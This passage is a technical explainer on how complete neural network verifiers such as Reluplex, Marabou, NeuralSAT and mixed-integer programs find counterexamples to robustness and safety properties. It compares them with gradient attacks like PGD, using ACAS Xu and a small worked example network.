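# Complete neural network verifiers as generators of adversarial counterexamples

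## Background: verification questions, counterexamples and gradient attacks

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove mathematical statements about what a trained network does. A test covers only the inputs it runs, while a verifier is a program that covers every input in a region at once. A complete verifier can prove a true statement or find a counterexample to a false one, meaning a concrete input on which the network violates it. Researchers built verifiers mainly to produce proofs. Gradient attacks also search for counterexamples and need much less computation, but they cannot prove that a statement is true.

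### Properties

To prove a network correct, we first have to define what correct means, and nobody can do this for most of the tasks we give to networks. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if we could define mathematically which pictures show a dog, we would probably not need the network. We can define narrower properties, such as that small changes to an image don't change its label, that a lending model ignores gender and ethnicity, or that a small network agrees with the large one it is meant to replace.

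A property, or specification, consists of an input region $X$ and a set of constraints on the output. A network $N$ has the property if

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\ N(x) \text{ satisfies the constraints.}$$

One network, one property and one time limit together make an instance, the unit in which researchers count verification results.

The most common property is robustness. An image classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an image $x_0$ that the classifier correctly assigns to class $y_0$, and a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, the input region usually contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$. The output constraint is that $y_0$ keeps the highest score. A counterexample to this property is an adversarial example, a slightly changed image that the network misclassifies.

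Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, put the question as a minimisation problem. If $f_y(x)$ is the score of class $y$, the margin at $x$ is

$$m(x) = f_{y_0}(x) - \max_{y \neq y_0} f_y(x).$$

The margin is positive when the correct class scores higher than every other class. If it is zero or negative, some other class scores at least as high. The classifier is robust around $x_0$ exactly when the smallest margin in the region is positive, so one number replaces the list of output constraints.

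The other standard case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues advisories to hold course or turn. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored neural networks that do the same job in under 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses an early prototype of these networks as its test case. The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds) and five outputs, which are scores for the five possible advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each network also has six layers between its inputs and outputs, with 300 ReLUs in total. A ReLU is the function max(0, z),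 which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

Among the ten rules that Katz and colleagues wrote for these networks, the third concerns an intruder dead ahead and closing. Its region is a box:

- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet;
- a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead;
- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite;
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder.

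At those speeds the two are less than a second apart. The output constraint requires that "clear of conflict", the advisory to carry on, not have the lowest score. The margin for this constraint is the clear-of-conflict score minus the lowest of the other four.

### Searching for a violation

A property is a claim about every input in $X$, and there are too many to test individually. Its negation is that some $x$ in $X$ has $m(x) \le 0$. Solvers are well suited to checking the negation because they search for values that satisfy a list of constraints. A verifier therefore encodes the input region, the network's arithmetic and the negated output constraint, and searches for an input that satisfies them all.

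This explains why the terms mean the opposite of what a newcomer might expect. "Sat", for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists and the property is false, while "unsat" means that the region contains no counterexample and the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the specification files at VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, follow the same convention and describe the counterexample rather than the desired behaviour. For robustness, the file describes an image within the radius to which the network gives any of the other labels.

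A run can also end without an answer because the program runs out of time, crashes or gives up. Katz and colleagues saw all three outcomes (proof, counterexample and no answer) when they checked their rules. Their solver proved the head-on rule on all 42 networks tested. It ran out of time on a rule against strong turns when the vertical separation is large. Another rule required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when a slow intruder is far away, and the solver found counterexamples on 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A counterexample shows that a network breaks the rule as written, but a person still has to decide whether to change the network or the rule.

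A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, given enough time and exact arithmetic, it always ends with either a proof or a counterexample. Most verifiers calculate with rounded numbers, so they don't strictly meet the condition of exact arithmetic. Incomplete verifiers are faster. They compute a lower bound on the smallest margin. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative one may mean either that a counterexample exists or that the bound is too loose. Under the conditions above, only a complete verifier always produces an actual counterexample when it can't prove the property.

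### Gradient attacks

Most people who want an adversarial example never open a verifier. They run projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack starts at some point $x^{0}$ in the region, either the original input or a random point near it. It computes the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, which tells for each input coordinate whether raising it would raise or lower the margin. It then moves every coordinate by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the margin. If the step has left the region, the attack moves the point back to the nearest point inside, which for a box means clipping each coordinate to its limits. In one line:

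$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_X\!\left(x^{t} - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla m(x^{t})\right),$$

where $\Pi_X$ is the projection back into $X$. The attack repeats this some tens or hundreds of times and succeeds as soon as it reaches a point with $m(x) \le 0$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the same step with a plus sign, because they raise the training loss instead of lowering the margin.

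PGD uses only local gradients, so it can get stuck at a local optimum when a better one exists elsewhere in the region. Practitioners therefore run it from many random starting points, which can make the attack considerably stronger. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), one image classifier kept 57.2% accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack with no restarts and 52.9% with 1,000 random restarts, though the second figure comes from a subset of 1,000 test images.

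PGD can miss a violation even after many random restarts. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that attacks relying on gradients alone will not find much better points than PGD does, but conceded that it does not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss. Indeed, if only a millionth of the region leads PGD to a violation, 100,000 random starts will miss it about nine times in ten.

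Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also attribute PGD's failures to its fixed step size and usual loss function. When a network is extremely confident in its answer, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. They show this on a classifier for small colour images whose gradients were zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing all its scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing any predictions, and PGD then found adversarial examples. The network had looked robust only because of the scale of its outputs. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) likewise describes robustness figures from PGD as particularly sensitive to how the attack is configured.

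Stronger suites, above all Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, reduce these problems. AutoAttack combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still lists it as the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. In Croce and Hein's tests of more than 50 published models, it cut the measured robust accuracy of 13 by more than 10%. They recommend it as a minimal test for new defences, not a conclusive one. An input that violates the property disproves it, whatever method produced the input, but a failed attack shows only that the search found no such input with the settings and starting points it used.

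### The price of a definite answer

A complete verifier has to return an answer even when an attack stops without finding a counterexample, and the worst of these cases are hard. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a property made of linear inequalities is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. All known algorithms for this problem take exponential time in the worst case, and none can run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

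Katz and colleagues argued for this by turning a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false terms, and the task is to make at least one term true in every clause. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. A network can compute this for all $n$ clauses and add up the results. The sum reaches $n$ only if every clause holds, so an input that drives the output to $n$ is a solution of the formula. A few extra ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

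Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the argument and closed them. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. One of their repairs shows that if a violating input exists, then one exists that takes only a modest number of digits to write down. A false property therefore always has a short counterexample, though finding it may take a long time. Nobody knows of a comparably short certificate that exists for every true property.

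The exponential running time comes from the ReLUs. Each is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, returning 0. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly check for a violation. With $n$ ReLUs there are up to $2^n$ combinations of states. For one ACAS Xu network, that is up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$.

No verifier goes through every case, and the worst case is a poor guide to typical running time. Checking the ACAS Xu rules once took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that at VNN-COMP 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Verifiers still time out on larger networks. On 60,000 robustness tasks for six image classifiers, the competition's winning verifier failed to finish 2,994 within 1,000 seconds,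 including 14% of the tasks for one network. Knowing that the problem is NP-complete doesn't help predict which instances will be slow, so every instance has a time limit.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

The difference between the two kinds of search shows up already in a network with one input and two ReLUs. Let $x$ lie in the region $[-1, 1]$, and let the network output the margin itself:

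$$m(x) = 1 - 0.8\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 6\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(-x - 0.8).$$

The property is that $m(x) > 0$ on the whole region, and it is false. Below $x = -0.8$ the second ReLU switches on and the margin becomes $5.8 + 6x$, which reaches zero at $x = -29/30$. Every input in $[-1, -29/30]$ is a counterexample, and the worst is $x = -1$, with a margin of $-0.2$. The counterexamples make up one sixtieth of the region.

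PGD's fate depends entirely on where it starts.

| Starting point | Margin there | Slope | Where PGD ends | Share of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | $1 - 0.8x$ | $-0.8$ | $x = 1$, margin 0.2 | 50% |
| from −0.8 to 0 | 1 | 0 | where it started | 40% |
| below −0.8 | $5.8 + 6x$ | 6 | $x = -1$, margin −0.2 | 10% |

With a step size of 0.1, an attack started at $x = 0.35$ moves right, because the margin falls as $x$ grows, until it reaches the edge at 1. The margin would keep falling beyond the edge, so each further step is projected back to 1, and the margin stays at 0.2, down from 0.72 at the start. At $x = -0.5$ both ReLUs are off, so the gradient is zero and the attack never moves. The same happens at $x = 0$, the centre of the region, where PGD starts unless the starting point is randomised. From $x = -0.85$ the first step leads to $-0.95$, where the margin is 0.1. The second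 step overshoots to $-1.05$, and the projection returns the point to $-1$, which is a counterexample.

One random start therefore succeeds with probability 0.1. Ten independent starts succeed with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, about 65%, and 44 starts raise it above 99%, which takes little compute on a network with one input. If a network had five inputs and PGD succeeded only when each input started in a particular tenth of its range, one start in 100,000 would succeed. On the one-input network, SMT solvers, mixed-integer programs and branch-and-bound verifiers do not depend on a random start, because each has to handle the case in which the second ReLU is active before it can stop without a counterexample.

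## How SMT solvers such as Marabou arrive at a violating input

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. It extends satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables can be made true. A SAT solver guesses a value for one variable, works out which other values follow, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. It continues until it finds values that make the formula true or shows that none exist. An SMT formula can also contain statements from another area of mathematics, such as inequalities between real numbers, and a solution must obey the rules of that area (the "theory").

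Most SMT solvers use a design called DPLL(T), which divides the work between a SAT solver and a theory solver. The SAT solver treats every inequality as a true-or-false variable and proposes a combination of values. The theory solver checks whether any real numbers satisfy the whole combination. If none do, the SAT solver has to propose another.

A neural network fits this format because a ReLU is a choice between two linear cases. If $z$ is the ReLU's input and $a$ its output, then either $z \ge 0$ and $a = z$, or $z \le 0$ and $a = 0$. The rest of the network consists of linear equations.

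### The example network in four cases

For the one-input network, the solver receives these constraints:

$$-1 \le x \le 1, \quad z_1 = x, \quad z_2 = -x - 0.8, \quad a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1), \quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),$$

$$m = 1 - 0.8a_1 - 6a_2, \quad m \le 0.$$

The last constraint is the negated property. Two ReLUs give four cases, and each is a small linear problem.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs in this case | Condition $m \le 0$ | Result |
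|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | $-0.8 \le x \le 0$ | $1 \le 0$ | infeasible |
| on | off | $0 \le x \le 1$ | $1 - 0.8x \le 0$, so $x \ge 1.25$ | infeasible |
| on | on | $x \ge 0$ and $x \le -0.8$ | (no such input) | infeasible |
| off | on | $-1 \le x \le -0.8$ | $5.8 + 6x \le 0$, so $x \le -29/30$ | feasible |

In the last case the solver returns a point between $-1$ and $-29/30$. If it returns $x = -29/30$, the full answer also contains $z_1 = -29/30$, $a_1 = 0$, $z_2 = a_2 = 1/6$ and $m = 0$.

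The satisfying assignment already contains the counterexample. Once the input is fixed, the equations allow each of the other variables only the value that the network computes. An assignment that satisfies every constraint therefore describes a run of the network on an input in the region, with an output that violates the property. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that anyone can check it by running the network. An unsat answer needs a proof tree that covers all the cases, and that tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

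Going through the cases like this works only for tiny networks. Katz and colleagues gave four general-purpose SMT solvers eight easy queries about ACAS Xu networks. Each query was to find an input that pushes one output above a constant, and all eight had solutions. With a four-hour limit, two solvers answered none and the other two answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, answered three within a second each but timed out whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues built for such queries, answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

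### Reluplex: repair first, split later

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex assigns every variable a value so that the equations always hold, but some values may temporarily fall outside their bounds. At each step, it picks a variable that is out of bounds and corrects it by changing another variable in the same equation. It stops when every variable is within its bounds, or when one is out of bounds and no other variable can be changed to correct it.

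Simplex cannot express a ReLU, so Reluplex stores the ReLU's input and output as two separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU. It first brings all variables within their bounds and then repairs the ReLUs whose output doesn't match their input, one at a time. A repair changes either the input or the output, which may push other variables out of bounds again.

A run on the example network could start at $x = 0$ with both ReLU outputs at 0. The margin is then 1, above its limit of 0, and raising either output would lower it. Suppose simplex raises $a_2$ to $1/6$, which brings the margin to 0. This violates the second ReLU constraint, because the input $z_2$ is still $-0.8$. Reluplex repairs it by setting $z_2$ to $1/6$ as well, and the equation $z_2 = -x - 0.8$ then moves $x$ to $-29/30$. The first ReLU constraint still holds, because its input is negative and its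 output is 0. All constraints are now satisfied, so the solver has found a counterexample without splitting into cases.

If simplex raises $a_1$ instead, the margin reaches 0 at $a_1 = 1.25$, and repairing the ReLU takes $x$ to 1.25, outside the region. Simplex moves $x$ back to 1, a second repair lowers $a_1$ to 1, the margin rises to 0.2, and the solver can raise $a_1$ to 1.25 again. This loop could go on forever, so Reluplex counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on it once the count reaches 5, a limit Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. If the first ReLU is on, $x$ is at least 0, the second ReLU must be off, and the margin can't fall below 0.2. If the first ReLU is off, only $a_2$ can lower the margin, and the repairs lead to $-29/30$ as before.

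Reluplex also tightens the limits during the search. From $x \le 1$ it can derive $a_1 \le 1$, which would end this loop without a split. If the limits show that a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative, the ReLU becomes a linear equation. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the state of all the others. When two limits contradict each other, Reluplex identifies the split that caused the conflict and undoes all later splits at once.

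### The counterexamples on ACAS Xu

Reluplex found violations of two of the ten ACAS Xu rules. The first rule is that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advisory. Finding its 35 violations took 82,419 seconds in total, or about 39 minutes per network. The second rule, which Katz and colleagues tested on one network, is that after a "weak left" advisory, if the vertical separation is large, the network should either repeat "weak left" or switch to "clear of conflict". Reluplex needed 40,102 seconds, more than 11 hours, and 116,697 splits to find an input on which the network does neither.

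Simulations had revealed this second discrepancy between the network and the original lookup table before the verifier confirmed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also searched for adversarial examples around five arbitrary points on one network, at five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Around one point, Reluplex found them at radii of 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 in 24, 239 and 135 seconds respectively, and took 609 seconds to prove that there were none at 0.025. Around three of the five points, it found none at any radius. Repeating the query with different radii brackets the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Researchers later used Reluplex this way to measure how close attacks come to finding the nearest one.

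### Marabou

Marabou began as a from-scratch reimplementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which most of the original parts have been replaced or rebuilt.

During preprocessing, Marabou simplifies the constraints, merges variables that must be equal and passes the input limits through the network to narrow the range of every neuron. Merging renumbers the variables, so Marabou keeps a map from the new numbers to the old ones to translate any counterexample back to the original variables. Each time the search reaches a new state, Marabou tightens the ranges again, by default with a method that bounds each neuron by linear functions of the neurons before it. If a ReLU's input range no longer includes both positive and negative values, the search doesn't need to branch on it.

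*Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) summarizes the main search as a loop. A linear-programming solver looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints. If it finds none, the current branch of the search contains no counterexample. If it finds some, Marabou checks whether they also satisfy the actual ReLU constraints. If so, they are a counterexample. Otherwise, Marabou splits the problem and repeats the process on each part.

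Marabou can also spread a query over several processors. In split-and-conquer mode, it cuts the query into independent pieces. By default, it divides the input ranges if the network has ten inputs or fewer and splits on ReLUs otherwise. In portfolio mode, every processor works on the whole query with a different random seed. The seeds matter because Marabou 2.0 uses a randomised local search instead of repairing ReLUs in the Reluplex manner, as it did before.

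### Minimising the sum of infeasibilities

Reluplex's repairs can undo each other, as in the loop above. In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) replaced these repairs with a search that measures how far the current values are from a real run of the network.

The search starts from a relaxation, an easier problem that allows all real behaviour of the network and some impossible behaviour. If the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the relaxation allows every output $a$ in a triangle:

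$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The error of the ReLU is $\min(a - z,\ a)$. The first term is zero if the ReLU behaves correctly in its active state, the second if it behaves correctly in its inactive state. The sum of infeasibilities adds up these errors:

$$f_{\text{soi}} = \sum_{\text{ReLUs}} \min(a - z,\ a).$$

Within the relaxation, the sum is never negative. It is zero exactly when every ReLU constraint is satisfied, in which case the values form a genuine counterexample.

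A linear-programming solver can't minimise this sum directly because of the minimum inside it. The procedure, DeepSoI, therefore picks one of the two terms for each ReLU and minimises the resulting linear function, whose lowest value is the cost $c$ of that choice. It then proposes a change by picking a ReLU at random and switching its term. If the new cost is $c'$, the procedure accepts the change with probability

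$$\min\left(1,\ e^{-\beta(c' - c)}\right),$$

where Wu, Zeljić and colleagues set $\beta$ to 10. It always accepts a lower cost and sometimes accepts a higher one, which lets it escape from local minima. A cost of zero ends the search with a counterexample. After a set number of rejections, two in most of the experiments, DeepSoI gives up and the solver splits on a ReLU. It prefers the ReLU whose switches have recently changed the cost most.

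On the example network, the relaxation allows $x = -0.5$ with $a_1 = 0.25$ and $a_2 = 0.15$, which gives a margin of $-0.1$. This candidate is spurious because at that input both ReLUs in the real network output 0 and the margin is 1. DeepSoI begins with the inactive term for both ReLUs and finds a lowest cost of $1/6$. Switching the second ReLU to its active term lowers the cost to 0, at an input of $-29/30$ or less. Switching the first ReLU instead would raise the cost to 0.6, and DeepSoI would accept that switch only about 1.3% of the time.

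Wu, Zeljić and colleagues tested the method on 990 robustness queries about 11 image networks, with one hour of CPU time each. A baseline, which splits and solves only the relaxation, settled 463. Adding DeepSoI raised this to 711 with the same splitting rule and 730 with the new one. A mixed-integer program settled 673. All ran on CPUs, and the comparison left out verifiers that use GPUs, including α,β-CROWN.

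The gain seems to come largely from queries that have a counterexample. In a separate test on 360 queries, raising the number of tolerated rejections from 1 to 6 increased the counterexamples found from 192 to 207, while the number of proofs stayed between 89 and 91.

Gradient attacks might have found the same counterexamples with less computation, so Wu, Zeljić and colleagues compared their method with AutoAttack. In each of 120 cases, covering 40 handwritten digits and three small networks, they used AutoAttack to find the smallest perturbation it could. They then had the verifier search for a smaller one that led to the same wrong label, reducing the radius by 2% at a time until it proved that none existed or 30 minutes ran out. The verifier found a closer adversarial example in 53.3% of the cases. In those cases, it reduced the distance by 26.3% on average and by 58% at most.

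AutoAttack's distances were therefore well above the minimum in many of these cases. The attack still found an adversarial example in each of them, so the experiment measures how close attacks get to the minimum distance, not how often they miss a violation. The networks were also small, with 512 to 1,536 ReLUs.

### Does Marabou run an attack first?

Many verifiers run a gradient attack before their main search, which makes it hard to tell which part found a counterexample. The Marabou team's accounts of its tool mention no such step. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the team's own description, which lists a single solving strategy combining convex optimisation, bound tightening and split-and-conquer. Isac's tutorial of July 2026 likewise describes a loop that begins with the linear-programming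 solver. These accounts are too short to rule out an optional attack in the current code, but they suggest that Marabou's counterexamples come mainly from the search itself.

### NeuralSAT and learned clauses

Reluplex jumps back over irrelevant splits after a conflict but doesn't record the cause, so it may reach the same conflict in another branch. Modern SAT solvers avoid this with conflict-driven clause learning, which finds the guesses responsible for a conflict and adds a clause to the formula that forbids that combination.

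*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, a verifier that applies this technique to neural networks. NeuralSAT gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable for whether it is active. It guesses the state of one ReLU, then its theory solver tightens the bounds and checks whether a violation is still possible. The bounds may also determine the states of other ReLUs. If no violation is possible, NeuralSAT learns a clause and backtracks. If every ReLU has a state and the linear constraints still have a solution, it returns sat. It occasionally restarts with a different order of guesses but keeps the learned clauses.

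On the example network, NeuralSAT might first try the case where the first ReLU is on. The second must then be off and the margin is at least 0.2, so NeuralSAT rules out this case and adds the constraint that the first ReLU is off. It next tries the case where the second is also off. The margin there is 1, so it adds the constraint that the second is on. The remaining case, with the first ReLU off and the second on, contains the counterexample.

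A learned clause follows from the constraints, so it never excludes a counterexample. Learned clauses can save a lot of work in a proof, which has to close every branch. A search for a counterexample can stop in the first branch that contains one, so clauses help only if the solver would otherwise have spent time in empty branches first. If counterexamples are easy to reach, the solver may finish before it has learned any useful clauses.

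The length of the clauses matters too. In a network with $n$ ReLUs, a clause about $c$ of them rules out $2^{n-c}$ of the $2^n$ combinations of states, so leaving out one unnecessary ReLU doubles the number ruled out. Duong and colleagues report clauses of 16 ReLUs on average for a network with 62,464. A clause of that length rules out only one in 65,536 combinations. *PICID* (2025), which adds clause learning to Marabou, shortens clauses by examining the proof that a branch is empty and keeping only the guesses that the proof uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) had proposed such proofs as a source of clauses and noted that existing verifiers with clause learning did not use them.

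The experiments with NeuralSAT provide little evidence about whether learned clauses help to find counterexamples. The full program solved 58 of 60 hard instances within half an hour each, 20 more than a version without restarts. But both versions learned clauses, and the property was true in every solved instance, so none of those instances had a counterexample.

In a broader comparison, NeuralSAT found counterexamples for all 136 instances known to have one, against 133 for α,β-CROWN and 66 for the better of two Marabou versions, which could not run on the larger networks. But NeuralSAT starts its clause-learning search only if a random attack and then PGD fail, and Duong and colleagues don't report how many of the 136 counterexamples came from each method. The later tool paper by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, *NeuralSAT*, describes a parallel version whose branches share learned clauses. On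 the 2024 competition benchmarks, this version found 981 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 982, but the paper again doesn't separate counterexamples found by the attacks from those found by the search.

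## How mixed-integer programming finds the worst or the nearest violating input

A mixed-integer program minimises or maximises an objective subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Depending on the objective, the solver returns the input on which the network fails by the widest margin or the failing input closest to a given point. An SMT solver, by contrast, stops at the first assignment that satisfies its constraints, which could be any violating input.

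### Encoding a ReLU

Linear constraints alone can't describe a ReLU, but they can with the help of one variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1. Let $z$ be the ReLU's input and $a$ its output, and suppose that $z$ always lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. The encoding is

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le u\delta, \qquad a \le z - l(1 - \delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If $\delta = 0$, the first and third constraints force $a$ to be 0, so $a \ge z$ means $z$ can't be positive. The fourth constraint becomes $a \le z - l$, which holds anyway because $z$ is at least $l$. If $\delta = 1$, the second and fourth constraints give $a = z$, and $z$ can't be negative. Every solution therefore satisfies $a = \max(0, z)$, which is the ReLU function. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) proves this and uses the encoding to build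 a complete verifier.

A solver begins by letting $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. The constraints then allow exactly the triangle that DeepSoI uses as its relaxation. If some $\delta$ comes out as a fraction, the solver splits the problem into one part with $\delta = 0$ and one with $\delta = 1$, and solves the relaxation of each. It discards any part whose bound is no better than the best solution found so far. This method is called branch and bound, and each linear program after a split is a node of the search tree.

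### Why tight bounds matter

The verifier has to calculate $l$ and $u$ before the search starts, and loose values enlarge the triangle. In the example network, the second ReLU's input $-x - 0.8$ lies between $-1.8$ and $0.2$. With these bounds, the lowest margin that the relaxation allows at an input $x$ is $0.2x$, which is smallest at $x = -1$. At that input, the relaxation allows only the ReLU outputs that the real network computes, 0 and 0.2, so solving one linear program finds the worst input and proves that no other input is worse.

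Suppose the verifier uses the symmetric bounds $-1.8$ and $1.8$, which are also valid. At $x = -1$ the relaxation lets the second ReLU output 1 instead of 0.2, and the margin appears to fall to $-5$. The solver has to split on that ReLU to get the right answer.

A ReLU with $u \le 0$ or $l \ge 0$ needs no $\delta$ because it is a linear equation, as in Reluplex. Whether a ReLU can change state depends on the input region. If $x$ only ranged over $[0, 1]$, the second ReLU in the example would always be off and could be removed from the problem.

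Mixed-integer programs can handle networks with far more ReLUs than any solver could split on, because only the ReLUs that can change state within the region around an input need a binary variable. In one classifier for small colour images with 107,496 ReLUs, Tjeng and colleagues found that on average only 1,906 could change state. The number also depends on training. Two of their handwritten-digit classifiers had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs, but were trained with different robust training methods. One had 121 ReLUs per image that could change state and took 3.5 seconds on average to verify, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds.

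### Any violation, the worst one or the nearest one

The same encoding supports three queries.

| Query | Objective | Constraints besides the network |
|---|---|---|
| any violation | none | $x$ in the region, $m(x) \le 0$ |
| lowest margin | minimise $m(x)$ | $x$ in the region |
| nearest violation to $x_0$ | minimise the distance from $x$ to $x_0$ | $x$ a valid input, $m(x) \le 0$ |

A classifier's margin contains a maximum over all the wrong classes. Tjeng and colleagues first rule out any class whose upper bound lies below another's lower bound, then encode the maximum with one extra 0-or-1 variable for each remaining class.

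The last query can measure distance in several ways. To minimise the largest change to any pixel, the program adds one variable $t$ with $t \ge x_j - x_{0,j}$ and $t \ge x_{0,j} - x_j$ for every pixel $j$, and minimises $t$. To minimise the sum of all changes, it adds one such variable per pixel and minimises their sum. Straight-line distance makes the objective quadratic, which some solvers also accept. None of these distances needs additional integer variables.

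On the example network, the lowest margin is $-0.2$, at $x = -1$. The violation nearest to $x = 0$ is $x = -29/30$, where the margin is 0. The nearest violation usually lies on the boundary like this, because moving any closer to the starting point would restore the correct output.

The nearest violation takes more work to find. The first relaxation allows a margin of 0 at $x = 0$, so its minimum distance is 0. The solver then splits on the second ReLU, and the half where that ReLU is off contains no violation. In the other half, the relaxation's nearest solution is $x = -27/28$, which is slightly closer than any real violation because the relaxation lets the first ReLU output $1/56$ instead of 0. Fixing the first ReLU as off rules out this point and gives the nearest real violation, $x = -29/30$.

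### Counterexamples that arrive before the proof

During the search, the solver tracks the objective value of the best feasible solution found so far and a bound that no solution can beat. That solution is optimal when the two values are equal, but the solver can find a counterexample long before then.

With the loose bounds above, the solver splits on the second ReLU. If it first examines the half where that ReLU is on, it finds $x = -1$ with a margin of $-0.2$. It hasn't yet examined the other half, where the bounds allow a margin as low as $-5$. It must continue in order to answer the lowest-margin query, even though $x = -1$ already disproves the property.

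In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) stop the solver when it finds a violating input or when its bound proves that none exists, because verification depends only on the sign of the lowest margin.

Every input in the region gives a feasible solution to the lowest-margin query, because running the network on it fills in all the other variables. The solver can therefore find solutions easily and only has to improve them until the margin is no longer positive. In the nearest-violation query, even the first solution has to be a violation. Each later solution is a closer counterexample, and if time runs out, the distance to the nearest violation lies between the solver's lower bound and the shortest distance found.

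### How Tjeng and colleagues made the search fast

Tjeng and colleagues calculate bounds on each ReLU's input in stages. They start with interval arithmetic, which uses the lowest and highest values of one layer's neurons to bound the values in the next. This is fast, but the bounds get looser in deeper layers. If they are tight enough to prove that a ReLU can't change state, Tjeng and colleagues stop there, because a tighter bound would not simplify the encoding further. Otherwise they solve linear programs to find the highest and lowest input to that ReLU in the relaxed network.

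They also calculate the bounds only for the region around the given image, rather than for all possible images, and keep separate values of $l$ and $u$ instead of one symmetric limit. They measured the effect of each choice by removing one at a time on the faster of the two digit classifiers above, letting every pixel change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Version | Mean time per image | Mean number of nodes | Timed out |
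|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 3.5 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| linear programs for all bounds | 7.8 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| bounds for all possible images | 58 s | 650 | 0.5% |
| symmetric limits | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3% |

The 58 seconds exclude about an hour spent once on bounds that all images can share. With symmetric limits, calculating the bounds took most of the time.

The full method needed no splitting for over 95% of the images. In about 10 hours on eight processors, it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. Tjeng and colleagues also report that it found adversarial examples for every image on which PGD succeeded and for some on which PGD failed.

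The results depend on the optimisation solver. Tjeng and colleagues used Gurobi. When they gave the same encoding to two free solvers, Cbc found adversarial examples for 4.30% of the images and GLPK for 3.50%, and both ran out of time on some of the others. With GLPK, the complete verifier found fewer violations than PGD, which found them for 4.11%.

Newer verifiers keep the encoding but calculate bounds differently. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, mainly uses a different search that runs on graphics processors. According to the team's description in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, it also uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks, with bounds from α-CROWN, which tightens them by gradient ascent.

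### When only a few pixels may change

The properties so far let every pixel change a little, but another kind lets a few pixels change by any amount. Gradients are poorly suited to this problem because they describe the effect of small changes, while the attacker has to choose which pixels to change and then change them a lot. A 28-by-28 image has about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ sets of five pixels to choose from.

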